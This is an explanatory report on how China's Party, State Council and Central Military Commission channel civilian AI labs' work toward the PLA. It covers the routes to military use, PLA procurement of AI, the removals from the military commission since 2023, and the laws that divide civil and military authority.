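# How China's state directs civilian AI labs towards military work, and what becomes of their safety commitments

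## What does it mean for a civilian AI lab to be given military work?

China's Communist Party governs artificial intelligence (AI) through two bodies. The State Council, China's central government, regulates and funds civilian AI through its ministries. The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and runs its AI. A civilian AI lab is a company, university or research institute that develops AI and is not part of the PLA or of a defence conglomerate, a large state-owned enterprise that mainly supplies the PLA.

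Some of these labs' work still reaches the military. "Military tasking" covers every way the state makes this happen, from a contract won by bidding to a legal order. These routes differ in whether the lab knows of the military use and whether it could decline. Both differences matter for developers' promises about safe use, since a firm that never learns who its users are cannot keep a promise to screen them.

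### The Party, the government and the army

On paper, the government and the military have separate lines of command. The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (English text, 2008) makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) responsible to the National People's Congress, the legislature, and covers the CMC and the State Council in separate sections. In practice, the Party leads both. Its charter, the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (Qiushi's English version, 2023), describes it as the "leadership core" of Chinese socialism, and it can instruct the government and the military together. In 2016, for example, the Party's Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC jointly issued an opinion on combining economic and defence construction, according to Kania's testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil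 Fusion* (2023).

The PLA is a party army. It pledges allegiance to the Party, whereas the army of a liberal democracy owes allegiance to the constitution. Most PLA officers are Party members, and a political commissar shares command of a unit with its commander (Li 2022). The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission (CMC), but the two have the same members. The South China Morning Post's *What is China's Central Military Commission and why is it so powerful?* describes them as "one organisation with different brands". The Party's leaders have a historical reason for keeping tight control. In 2015 the army newspaper PLA Daily warned that the Soviet regime fell because its party lost authority over the military, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military*. Even so, according to INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense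 University, civilian control remains weak and rests largely with Xi.

A civilian lab's regulator and its possible military customer therefore have different superiors below the Party leadership, so a ministry that approves a model for public release does not command the unit that may later use it.

### From civil-military integration to an "integrated national strategic system"

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces Chinese leaders' efforts to join the civilian and defence economies to Deng Xiaoping's civil-military integration in 1978, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the successor term, military-civil fusion, in 2007. Under Xi, the emphasis has shifted to bringing civilian technology, firms and universities into defence work.

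Xi took up military-civil fusion because earlier attempts had stalled. Kania lists the recurrent problems: too little coordination from the top, an arms industry that barely opened to newcomers, and poor sharing of resources. Xi appears to have made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, with Xi as director, and then set up counterparts in the provinces.

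Xi first spoke of an "integrated national strategic system" at a meeting of that commission in 2017. The phrase is hard to define. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, interprets it as more a process than a structure, in which the civilian, national security and military sectors gradually converge so that leaders can pool resources across all of them for strategic ends. He regards it as a larger successor to fusion. Cheung counted fewer than 20 mentions of the term a year on average in major Chinese media and defence outlets between 2017 and 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had raised it with military delegates at the legislature that March. According to Cheung, the sectors Xi wanted to integrate were still operating separately at that point.

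Meanwhile, the older term was disappearing. Officials had promoted fusion with policy papers and trade fairs until foreign criticism mounted, and Cheung writes that the authorities began censoring the term in 2019. Liza Tobin, then China director at the US National Security Council, credits Washington: "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China in *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). But McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the decline are unclear.

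China has continued its policy of military-civil fusion even though the term has disappeared from the Five-Year Plan, the government's main planning document. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, reports that the last two plan outlines do not mention the term, but that it is still in the Party charter, as revised in 2022, and that provincial fusion offices still operate. The 2021 plan promised deeper military-civil collaboration in science and technology, including AI. In the March 2026 plan, the government promises to improve "green channels" that speed civilian technology into the PLA. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, classes this passage as military-civil fusion, though the government does not use that label there.

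Military-civil fusion has persisted, but it has not necessarily succeeded. Tang takes the need for special channels as a hint that the ordinary ones work badly, and notes that civilian firms are often still shut out of the defence supply chain. Jessica Liao and Joshua Arostegui, writing in War on the Rocks in January 2026, also say that entrenched problems in the party-state system are holding back both fusion and military procurement reform.

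### The kinds of lab

A lab's freedom to choose depends partly on who owns and funds it. A private model developer such as DeepSeek has no public shareholders to inform about its customers. A listed AI firm has to disclose more, but its disclosures are financial and may not mention military use. The Shanghai exchange accepted a listing application from Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker, in March 2026. In *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, Sun (2026) found tax incentives, revenue figures and state-linked investors in Unitree's 364-page prospectus, but no reference to defence or the PLA. Sun treats this absence as evidence of how the system works. But a prospectus from a firm with no military business would also lack such references, so their absence alone does not show whether Unitree does military work.

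Private and listed firms are usually what McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, companies that do not themselves report state ownership. The three researchers consider it almost certain that many such vendors have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state.

The word "civilian" applies only loosely to Chinese universities. Seven institutions, the so-called Seven Sons of National Defense, have close and well-known links to the arms industry. Many others do some secret work. By 2017, more than 150 universities had obtained credentials for classified weapons research, according to figures from the journal Secrecy Work that Sun cites. McFaul and colleagues found that research institutions without well-documented defence links had won PLA contracts for products with clear military applications.

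State-backed laboratories are even closer to the government. In 2021, planners wanted national laboratories in AI, quantum information and several other fields, and Xi referred to using such laboratories for strategic projects in his 2023 remarks on integration. In an older example, the national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy's submarine academy founded a joint laboratory in 2016. The joint laboratory has since fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines.

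Institutes inside defence conglomerates, such as the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, are not civilian labs. Military work is their ordinary business, so nobody needs to direct them towards it. Civilian labs compete with these institutes for contracts and sit with them on technical committees.

### Five routes to military use

The most visible way for a lab to take on military work is to bid for a contract. The PLA has advertised equipment needs on a public website since 2015, partly to attract new suppliers, so labs know who the buyer is and can decline by not bidding. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid, using AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and fewer than half of them won anything. Many of the contracts are small, and the researchers think bidders are attracted by the work that may follow. A supplier that performs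 well can gain access to invitation-only or sole-source contracts, often at better margins than the civilian market allows, and registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and some prestige. A firm that turns the PLA down loses these commercial advantages.

State research projects are harder to classify. They include joint laboratories, grants, investment funds and competitions, and some are openly military. The PLA's ground force has run an annual contest for unmanned ground vehicles since 2016, and a CMC unit that began in Shenzhen looks for commercial technology it can quickly turn into a working capability. In 2018 the civilian Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to joint research with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. An institution that signs such an agreement knows it is working with the military, but individual researchers on the project may not. A civilian grant may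 also produce results that the PLA picks up years later. A private firm can stay out of a competition, but a public university has less freedom to decline, because the State Council told universities and research institutes in 2017 to deepen their involvement in defence research and weapons development. No source cited here documents a university that refused, or what happened to it.

The PLA may not need to deal with the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. A PLA unit can do this without the developer knowing, and so can an integrator, a firm that builds someone else's model into a system for a military customer. The developer can reliably refuse only before release, by withholding the weights. A licence that forbids military use helps only if the developer discovers the breach and can act on it.

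Unitree's robots offer a parallel in hardware. The company pledged in 2022 not to weaponise its machines, and two years later Chinese state television showed its robot dogs carrying rifles in a military exercise. Unitree blamed third parties for the modifications. Sun largely accepts this, and argues that the machines reached the military without an order, a classified contract or the company's consent. But a robot maker ships goods to a buyer and can ask questions, whereas a model developer has much less information about someone who downloads its model. One of Unitree's university customers had even written in procurement papers that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

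A lab could be given military work through a legal order or wartime mobilisation, the route American politicians have talked about most. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much the same claim three months later. The two speeches do not establish how far Chinese statutes reach. A lab under such an order would know that the state wanted its technology, though perhaps not for what purpose, and could not openly refuse without legal risk. Kania thinks coercion is certainly feasible, given the power of the party-state, but unlikely to work systematically or at scale, and she finds that Chinese policy has relied mainly on incentives and reform. War could change that balance, and Cheung thinks preparation for wartime contingencies, including stronger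 defence mobilisation, is apparently one of the priorities of national strategic integration.

Informal Party pressure leaves the least evidence. An official may let a company know what the Party expects without writing anything down, and the company may act before anyone asks. Researchers can document the circumstances in which this would happen. In Unitree's case, the industry ministry gave the company a status that brings tax and financing advantages, and the company reported 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in tax incentives for nine months of 2025. The ministry then appointed Unitree's founder vice chair of a standards committee on which a defence conglomerate's institute also sits. A lab under this kind of influence knows that the state favours it but may not know where its products end up. It can formally refuse, but it has to guess what the consequences would be.

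Sun concludes from a study of one robot company that militarisation is the default path for every commercially successful firm in a strategic sector. One company is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Kania expected in 2023 that the share of Chinese technology companies actively working with the PLA would stay limited in the near term, and Tang describes firms that cannot get into the defence supply chain, which also counts against Sun's conclusion. The incentives are documented, but claims that they amount to pressure, and that a given firm yielded to it, are usually inferences.

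### What open sources can and cannot show

Most public evidence concerns the first route. An award notice lists a supplier and a buyer, and often a price, so a researcher can show that a particular company sold something to the PLA. The notice does not prove that the product worked or that soldiers use it. Classified contracts do not appear in the public record, so McFaul and colleagues say that their collection almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and they do not claim that it is representative. Opaque ownership can also make a supplier's parent company impossible to identify.

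Other kinds of document support narrower conclusions. A statute shows that officials hold a power, but not that they have used it on an AI lab. Kania warns that the amount officials announce for an investment fund may differ from the amount they invest. She also reports that the Party has tightened its control over information, so the record for recent years may be thinner than for 2016 or 2017, when officials still publicized military-civil fusion.

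When official texts don't mention military-civil fusion, that is weak evidence in either direction. Guangdong province's plan for 2021 to 2025 has no substantial passage on fusion, but an appendix shows that the province meant to issue a separate plan for its "deep development". That separate plan has never become public. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* infers that a national plan of the same name almost certainly exists, though no outsider has produced a copy. The submarine-hunting laboratory in Qingdao once had "military-civil fusion" in its name but is now called the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology, so a search of recent records for the old phrase will miss it.

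## Who gives the orders on the military side?

Inside the PLA, orders run from the chairman of the CMC down through its departments, the armed services and the military institutes that work on AI. A private company is outside that chain of command. It must comply with contracts and laws, and any managers who are Party members must also follow Party discipline, but a general cannot order its engineers to build a targeting system, as he could a PLA institute. How much this protects a civilian lab depends on how the PLA buys AI and on what the Party can do to the people who supply it.

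### The chairman and the chain below him

The state constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the CMC's work, an arrangement officials call the "chairman responsibility system". The other members advise him and look after their own fields, but he makes the final decision.

Kim's *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC* presents the system as Xi's remedy for military agencies that kept information to themselves. It is a lawyer's self-published study that relies on secondary literature, so it needs some care. For instance, the constitutional clause is older than Xi's rule, so Xi enforced the principle rather than inventing it. But one episode Kim retells does show the problem. In January 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. When Gates raised the flight with President Hu Jintao, who was also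 chairman of the CMC, Hu appeared to be hearing about it for the first time.

Xi began a large reorganisation of the PLA in late 2015. Until then, four General Departments, for staff, political work, logistics and armaments, had run most of its business, and seven military regions had commanded its troops. Xi replaced the departments with fifteen bodies directly under the CMC, and the regions with five theatre commands. Under the official formula, the CMC manages the whole, the theatre commands fight, and the services build up their forces.

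Many units therefore answer to two authorities. An air brigade on the east coast would take combat orders from the Eastern Theatre Command but get its aircraft and software from the Air Force. A commander who had to rely on an AI system in a war might have had little say in choosing it.

The chairman responsibility system is also a test of loyalty. In January 2026 the authorities opened an investigation into Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. A PLA Daily editorial accused them of seriously trampling on the system, according to UDN's *「對黨不忠誠」中共軍委前副主席張又俠、參謀長劉振立遭開除黨籍軍籍*. The official statement on their expulsion in September accused them of forming cliques. Deutsche Welle's *清除最大權力政治隱患* (2026) takes this to mean that they had promoted their own people into a circle outside the chairman's control. Outsiders can rarely check such charges, because military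 prosecutors and courts keep the details secret.

### The bodies that deal with AI

Several bodies under the CMC share the work of building AI into command and weapons, which the PLA calls "intelligentization". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this as the third stage of modernisation, after the adoption of modern machinery and then of networks and data.

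The Equipment Development Department is the closest thing the PLA has to a central buyer. Xi created it in 2016 to replace the General Armament Department, and Kim describes it as overseeing weapons research and procurement for all the services. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force each also have their own equipment department, which manages their purchases. A naval sonar project and an air force drone project can therefore have different managers while both come under the central department's plans.

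The Science and Technology Commission looks further ahead. Its job is to manage defence science and find military uses for new technologies. Foreign writers often compare it to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Kim warns against equating the two because few primary sources describe the commission's budget, staff or projects. English-language readers also confuse it with the Central Science and Technology Commission, a separate Party body created in 2023 with a much wider remit.

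The Joint Staff Department helps the CMC to plan and command operations, so it is more likely to use AI than to buy it. Chinese military writers have long complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intent, decide on an operation, deploy their forces or cope with surprises, failings they call the "five incapables". Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software, which gathers information and proposes courses of action, as a way to make up for such weaknesses. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked suppliers for tools to forecast social unrest and political tension, and for at least one system to help operational commanders plan their response to major events. These tools would suit the Joint Staff Department's work, though this is an inference from what the department does.

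Two research institutions answer to the CMC. The Academy of Military Sciences develops doctrine as well as technology, and has an AI research centre that focuses on deep learning and on combining human and machine decisions. The National University of Defense Technology trains officers and engineers, and its researchers work on robotics and swarms of machines that coordinate their movements. The CMC can order either institution to take on a task, but it cannot get everything it needs this way because most of China's AI research happens elsewhere. In 2021, only one PLA institution ranked among the 20 most prolific publishers of AI articles in the country's largest academic database.

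The newest body is the Information Support Force, created in April 2024 when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined cyber, space and electronic warfare since 2015. The same reorganisation also created separate forces for aerospace and cyberspace, although Kim writes as though the Information Support Force alone replaced the old force. The Information Support Force is responsible for the networks that carry data between sensors, commanders and weapons. This gives it a large part in AI, because the PLA's main operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", relies on software to find weak points in an enemy's systems and on fast links to strike them.

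### One requirement, from need to acceptance

One of the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Public evidence covers some stages of such a purchase much better than others.

The need comes partly from the leadership and partly from the unit or institute that wants the equipment. In its military strategic guidelines, the leadership names the main opponent and the main direction of a possible war, which according to Kim have long been the United States and Taiwan. Planners turn the guidelines into equipment strategies and construction plans that cover 20, 10 and 5 years. The current five-year plan calls for the rapid fielding of autonomous weapons and drone swarms, so a system for controlling 80 aircraft fits it well. The unit or institute has to work out what it wants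 and write a specification. A figure such as 80 aircraft probably comes from this level, since a national plan would hardly go into such detail.

The size of a purchase probably determines who approves it. The Equipment Development Department oversees procurement as a whole, and a major weapon would need approval near the top. Most of the AI requests in the Georgetown collection were much smaller, and the PLA often allowed only three to six months for the whole acquisition, which leaves the CMC's central departments little time for a review. A service's equipment department, or the unit itself, probably decides on most of these smaller purchases within limits set from above, but this is an inference from the schedules.

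The budgets also suggest this. Probasco and colleagues found that most requests involved relatively small sums, which they take as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. A cheap prototype carries less risk for the official who approves it. A request for one also shows what the PLA was curious about in a given year, which may differ from what it later decides to equip its forces with.

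Outsiders can see the tender stage best. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the PLA published more than 9,000 unclassified requests related to AI. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly it described sensitive needs, and they think it gave so much detail because it was looking for new suppliers. But classified purchases are missing here too, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. If the PLA liked a prototype and wanted a secret version, it could order one without advertising.

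At the award stage, the buyer compares the bids and chooses a supplier, and the PLA often publishes the result. But readers cannot use the published study alone to identify the unit that wanted the 80-aircraft system or the company that may have built it. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them about sources.

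The buyer also decides on testing and acceptance. In conventional arms production, the PLA posts its own officers, known as military representatives, to suppliers' plants, where they check quality and accept the finished goods. A six-month software project may have a simpler procedure, in which the unit that wrote the specification tests the product and signs for it. In either case, acceptance means the supplier has fulfilled its contract. The PLA would still have to decide whether to buy more, connect the software to real aircraft and train people to use it. Tenders reveal none of this, and Kim notes that official plans don't either.

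### The removals since 2023

This system's leadership has changed almost completely. The Party appointed a seven-member Central Military Commission (CMC) in October 2022. Lianhe Zaobao's *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* covers the removals from the state version of the commission, which dates from March 2023.

| Member | Role | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in post |
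| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state post in August; the Party expelled him in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Lost his post in October 2025; the Party and the PLA expelled him |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his seat in 2023; a military court gave him a suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state post in August; the Party expelled him in September |
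| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost his seat in 2025; the Party and the PLA expelled him |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of the CMC's discipline commission | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

As of early December 2026, Xi and Zhang Shengmin were the only members left on the CMC, according to SBS's *중국, 군 수뇌부 잇단 낙마 속 인사제도 개편…충성·청렴 강조*. Zhang joined the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, when the Central Committee met in late October. His official biography, Xinhua's *受权发布丨张升民同志简历* (2026), also lists him as a deputy secretary of the Party's national discipline commission. He gave up leadership of the military's own discipline commission earlier in the year, as Caixin's *人事观察｜军委纪委书记张曙光、空军司令员王刚晋升上将* (2026) reported. His successor there, Zhang Shuguang, became a full general in July but has no seat on the CMC.

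The commission no longer has a member with experience of buying weapons. Zhang Youxia and Li Shangfu had both run the Equipment Development Department before their promotions. Neither of the two remaining members has run it, and Zhang Shengmin became known for political and disciplinary work.

The removals also reached the companies that supply the PLA. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) counted 34 disciplinary cases at the October meeting, of which 16 concerned the military and four the leaders of defence industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* gives names, though it relies on The Epoch Times, an outlet deeply hostile to the Party. Those named include former heads of conglomerates that make missiles, warships and nuclear technology, and Lei Fanpei, a senior official in the office of the Party's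 military-civil fusion commission.

A scholar told Radio Free Asia that the fallen industry leaders probably had ties to Zhang Youxia. That is plausible, since Zhang had run the PLA's equipment department and would have dealt with them constantly, but ordinary business contact would produce the same ties. Two of the executives lost their jobs in 2023 and 2024, well before the authorities moved against Zhang. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists charges of disloyalty, neglect of duty and bribes in return for promotions, but does not mention equipment contracts.

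Lower down, it is often unclear who is in charge. Observers quoted in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) said acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. At the October meeting, reporters tried to identify the new theatre commanders from the insignia on their uniforms. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*, which retells a South China Morning Post report, says that about 30 generals have come under investigation since 2023 and that nine more have disappeared from public view. Li Wei, the former political commissar of the Information Support Force, was one of nine military delegates who lost their seats in the national legislature in February 2026, according to Deutsche Welle's *9名將領被罷免人大代表職務 不含張又俠、劉振立* (2026).

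The effect of all this on procurement mostly has to be inferred. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a defence institute in Taiwan, expects the vacancies on the CMC to last until the 2027 Party congress, and thinks they could strengthen Xi's control while weakening the commission as a working body. Large programmes that need its approval might then take longer. Officials who have watched two former equipment chiefs fall may also hesitate to sign contracts, or may prefer a state-owned supplier that nobody will blame them for choosing. That would hurt private AI firms in particular, but there is no direct evidence of it.

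The tender record does not suggest that AI purchasing collapsed. The PLA published its 9,000 AI-related requests over the same two years in which Li Shangfu and the first defence executives lost their posts. However, the collection ends in December 2024, before the investigation of Zhang Youxia, and a two-year total could mask a slowdown within the period. Removing senior officials may also disrupt small purchases with short deadlines less than it disrupts work on a new missile or warship. The entrenched party-state problems that Liao and Arostegui describe also hold back procurement reform, so the removals are unlikely to fully explain any delay.

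The CMC has responded by tightening control over appointments. In December 2026 it announced new measures for choosing officers, with loyalty to the Party and personal honesty among the main criteria, and closer supervision of promotions. SBS's account of the measures does not mention how the PLA buys equipment.

### Does the chain of command reach a private firm?

The PLA's purchasing habits support the view that private firms are outside the chain of command. The PLA advertises for bids even on sensitive projects, and it would have less reason to risk exposing them if it could assign the work to a company. However, a government that can compel a supplier may still prefer to pay, because a willing firm usually does better work. Tenders therefore show how the PLA normally gets AI from companies, but not what it could do in an emergency.

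Defence conglomerates are a harder test because they are closer to the PLA than any private lab. Even there, the leaders punished in October were executives of state-owned companies, and the Party punished them as members of its Central Committee. The state can also dismiss them because it owns the firms they run. A private founder has no state owner above him in the same sense, and Party discipline applies directly to him only if he is a member. The Party could then investigate and expel him, which might ruin his business, but the sanction would come from its disciplinary bodies, not from a military superior. Party committees inside private companies, which have gained influence under Xi, also report to higher Party organisations, not to the PLA.

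The boundary may be hard to see in daily work. In a joint laboratory, PLA researchers follow orders and their civilian colleagues follow an agreement between the two institutions, but both may work on the same code. A military representative at a factory can reject a product and delay payment for it. His authority comes from the contract, but the company's staff might well treat his wishes as instructions.

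The distinction is weakest at the top because Xi is general secretary of the Party and president of the state as well as chairman of the CMC. He can pass a military demand down the civilian side without using the military chain. The October expulsions show how far the Party's authority extends. Besides officers and arms executives, they included Jin Zhuanglong, a former Party secretary of the industry ministry, which regulates and promotes much of China's civilian technology sector. A lab that received a request from such a ministry could not easily tell whether the request had started with the PLA.

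The distinction would be harder to maintain in wartime. The CMC has a National Defense Mobilization Department, which prepares the country to support the armed forces in a conflict. Its existence does not make a company's employees soldiers. Whether a private lab had to comply with a mobilisation demand would depend on what Chinese law lets the authorities requisition and which officials may issue the order.

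## Who directs civilian AI labs, and where do the two tracks meet?

In peacetime, no single office directs China's civilian AI labs. The Party sets broad goals, and agencies under the State Council turn them into plans, grants, permits and content rules. A lab may take money from one agency, need another's approval before it releases a model, and follow technical standards from a third. These agencies also share some of their work with the Central Military Commission (CMC).

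### Who plans, pays, permits and polices

Strategy begins with the Party's Central Committee, which issues recommendations for each Five-Year Plan. The government turns them into a detailed outline, which the legislature adopts. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, does most of the drafting. It also has a say in large investments such as data centres, so it can affect how much computing power a lab gets without directing its research.

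China's AI funding comes from both the state and private companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, and AI labs backed by local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also invest tens of billions of dollars. Companies of that size can probably do without state grants, but start-ups and university groups have less choice, and a funder can steer them by deciding which projects to pay for.

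The Ministry of Science and Technology used to manage many of the state's research projects. It gave up that work in a 2023 reorganisation and now concentrates on strategy and policy, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, software and manufacturing. It promotes technical standards and picks companies for support, as it did with Unitree.

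The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and controls which models reach the public. Under interim measures it issued with six other agencies in 2023, a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public generative AI service that could sway opinion. The filing works much like a licence because the agency can hold up a launch. The agency is also the working office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, so it has Party authority as well as a government mandate.

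These agencies have different kinds of power over a lab. The Cyberspace Administration can stop a product, but it has little reason to choose a lab's research topics. The science and industry ministries can make a topic attractive, but they cannot easily force a private company to work on it. A lab with its own money and no public product would deal less with all of them.

### The two Party commissions

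The Party links civilian and military work mainly through the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (the fusion commission), a body created in 2017 that Xi directs. Kania describes its job as coordinating economic and defence development at the highest level. The provinces and some cities have set up their own versions. In 2018 the leadership reportedly adopted a strategy outline for fusion, but it has not released the full text, so outsiders cannot check what the outline requires of the civilian ministries.

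The Central Science and Technology Commission followed in March 2023. Under the official *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, the commission deliberates on national science strategy, selects strategic research tasks and major projects, and decides how to arrange national laboratories and similar institutions. It also coordinates "the integration of military and civilian S&T development".

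The new commission replaced four leading groups, which had dealt with national laboratories, science and technology in general, reform of the research system, and long-term science planning. Three of the four belonged to the government, so the change moved authority to the Party.

Analysts disagree about how this affected the science ministry, which now serves as the commission's executive office. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) says the ministry was relegated to administrative duties after the commission took over its strategic planning. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* presents the same arrangement as a gain in power and influence. They could both be right, because the ministry can no longer set strategy alone, but its staff now prepare decisions for a body that MacroPolo places at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. A university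 that receives a research priority from the ministry has more reason than before to treat that priority as the Party's wish.

The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). He is also a vice premier. In October 2026 he discussed AI development and governance with foreign executives and academics who advise Tsinghua University's business school, including the chairman of their board, Tim Cook. He made the case for AI that benefits "all humanity" and, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), welcomed their support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an international body that China is promoting. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention defence, although the commission Ding directs has a mandate to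 join civilian and military research.

The two commissions' duties overlap, and the public record does not show exactly how they divide the work. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), an early assessment, predicted that the new commission would include military representatives, because overseeing fusion was one of its primary missions, but would mainly represent civilian interests. It also predicted that military matters would stay with the 2017 commission and with a leading group known as 995, named after a weapons programme that China began in 1999.

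That forecast concerned a commission that had barely started work. Naughton and colleagues noted that in mid-June 2023, three months after its creation, it had announced neither its members nor any public activity. They also left open how many of the existing military technology groups it would absorb. State media first reported a meeting that August.

The same reform turned the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council into an expert committee under the new science commission. The ethics commission now has less formal power to stop a project, and it advises the people responsible for bringing military and civilian research together.

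### The arms-industry regulator inside a civilian ministry

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) regulates the arms industry. It is part of the industry ministry, under the State Council, but it also has to work with the military. In a 2017 consultation draft on protecting arms-industry facilities, officials described the State Council's defence-industry regulator as led by both the State Council and the CMC.

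SASTIND regulates factories and promotes research. In 2016 it called for national defence laboratories and industry innovation centres, and it has since run "special action plans", according to Kania. The industry ministry set up a separate department to promote military-civil fusion. A robotics company could therefore ask one part of the ministry for a civilian subsidy and deal with another about a weapons project.

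This makes it easier for officials to notice a promising company and introduce it to the arms industry, but it doesn't prove that they pass information about every civilian applicant to SASTIND or the PLA.

### Rules that both sides issue

The State Council and the CMC issue some rules jointly because a CMC order binds only the armed forces, while a State Council decree binds ministries, local governments and companies. The regulations on protecting important military-industrial facilities needed both, so in May 2025 Xi signed an order as chairman of the CMC and Premier Li Qiang signed a State Council decree (Xinhua, *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities*, 2025).

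The regulations have 51 articles and took effect on 15 September 2025. They cover places where people research, produce, test or store important weapons and equipment, as well as data centres and communication stations. Nobody may enter or photograph a protected zone without permission, and offenders may face criminal punishment.

Civilian and military authorities share enforcement. Global Times' *China unveils regulations on protecting military industrial facilities* (2025) says the regulations assign duties to State Council departments, local governments, military authorities and the organisations that manage the sites. The managers must control access, prepare emergency plans and assess security risks. Industry regulators and local governments supervise them, and officials who write economic development plans must take the sites' protection into account.

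It is less clear whether a civilian lab could come under these rules. The 2017 draft covered the facilities of enterprises and public institutions that carried out defence research and production tasks, with no exception for private owners. A site also had to be on a protection list, which the defence-industry regulator and the CMC's equipment body would draw up together and the State Council and the CMC would approve. If the final version works the same way, a private company's data centre could qualify, but only if its weapons work was important enough for the list. Most of the small software purchases in the PLA's tenders probably would not be important enough. A lab that did qualify might need official permission to let outside safety testers onto the site.

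Nearly eight years passed between that draft and the final regulations. In the meantime, the legislature revised the parent law. CMC bodies drafted the revision, the State Council and the CMC submitted it together, and it took effect in August 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Military Installations Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. The revision may explain part of the delay, but the regulations took almost four more years after that.

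The State Council and the CMC jointly issued regulations on defence patents in 2004, but the two tracks manage their patents separately. A specialist agency examines each application, and the State Council's patent office grants the patent. The defence-industry regulator then manages patents from the civilian system, while the PLA's General Armament Department manages those from the military. A draft revision gives that department's role to its successor, the Equipment Development Department. The draft would also let the state use defence patents from publicly funded research, or license them to others, for defence needs. A lab that accepted such funding could therefore lose some control over who uses its invention.

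### How the National Defense Law divides the work

The legislature revised the National Defense Law in December 2020. Press coverage presented the change as a transfer of power to the military. Chan's *China's military takes charge of war powers with new defence law* reported that the revision weakened the State Council and gave the CMC authority to mobilise civilian resources. Comparing the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) with its *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defence* (2009) supports only part of this account.

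| Subject | 2009 text | 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defence policy | State Council formulates principles, policies and regulations | State Council develops policies and regulations |
| Defence research and production | State Council leads, together with the CMC | No real change |
| Weapons development plans | CMC approves them | CMC formulates them |
| Armed police | State Council and CMC lead its development together | CMC leads it alone |
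| Economic mobilisation | State Council leads | State Council leads |
| Coordination between the two | They may hold a meeting "when necessary" | They must set up a coordination mechanism |

The State Council did lose some authority, as it no longer formulates the "principles" of defence policy or shares leadership of the armed police. The second change was partly a formality, since NPC Observer's *NPCSC Passes New Criminal Law Amendment, Revises National Defense Law* (2020) describes the revision as codifying recent policies and practices.

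But the State Council kept defence research and production, the part of the law that matters most to AI labs. Broadly, the CMC decides which weapons the armed forces need, and the State Council leads the research and industry that supply them, though the CMC shares in that leadership. A civilian lab that accepts a defence project is therefore still under the State Council's agencies.

The boundary is less clear in cyberspace. The 2020 law gives the CMC unified leadership over the defence of land borders, seas, airspace and "other critical security domains", for which it gives outer space, the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace as examples. AI is not listed, but the list is open-ended, and much military AI would work in cyberspace anyway. Civilian agencies still help to administer cyberspace, so a company that builds AI tools to defend networks could have a civilian regulator while working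 in an area where the CMC sets the overall direction.

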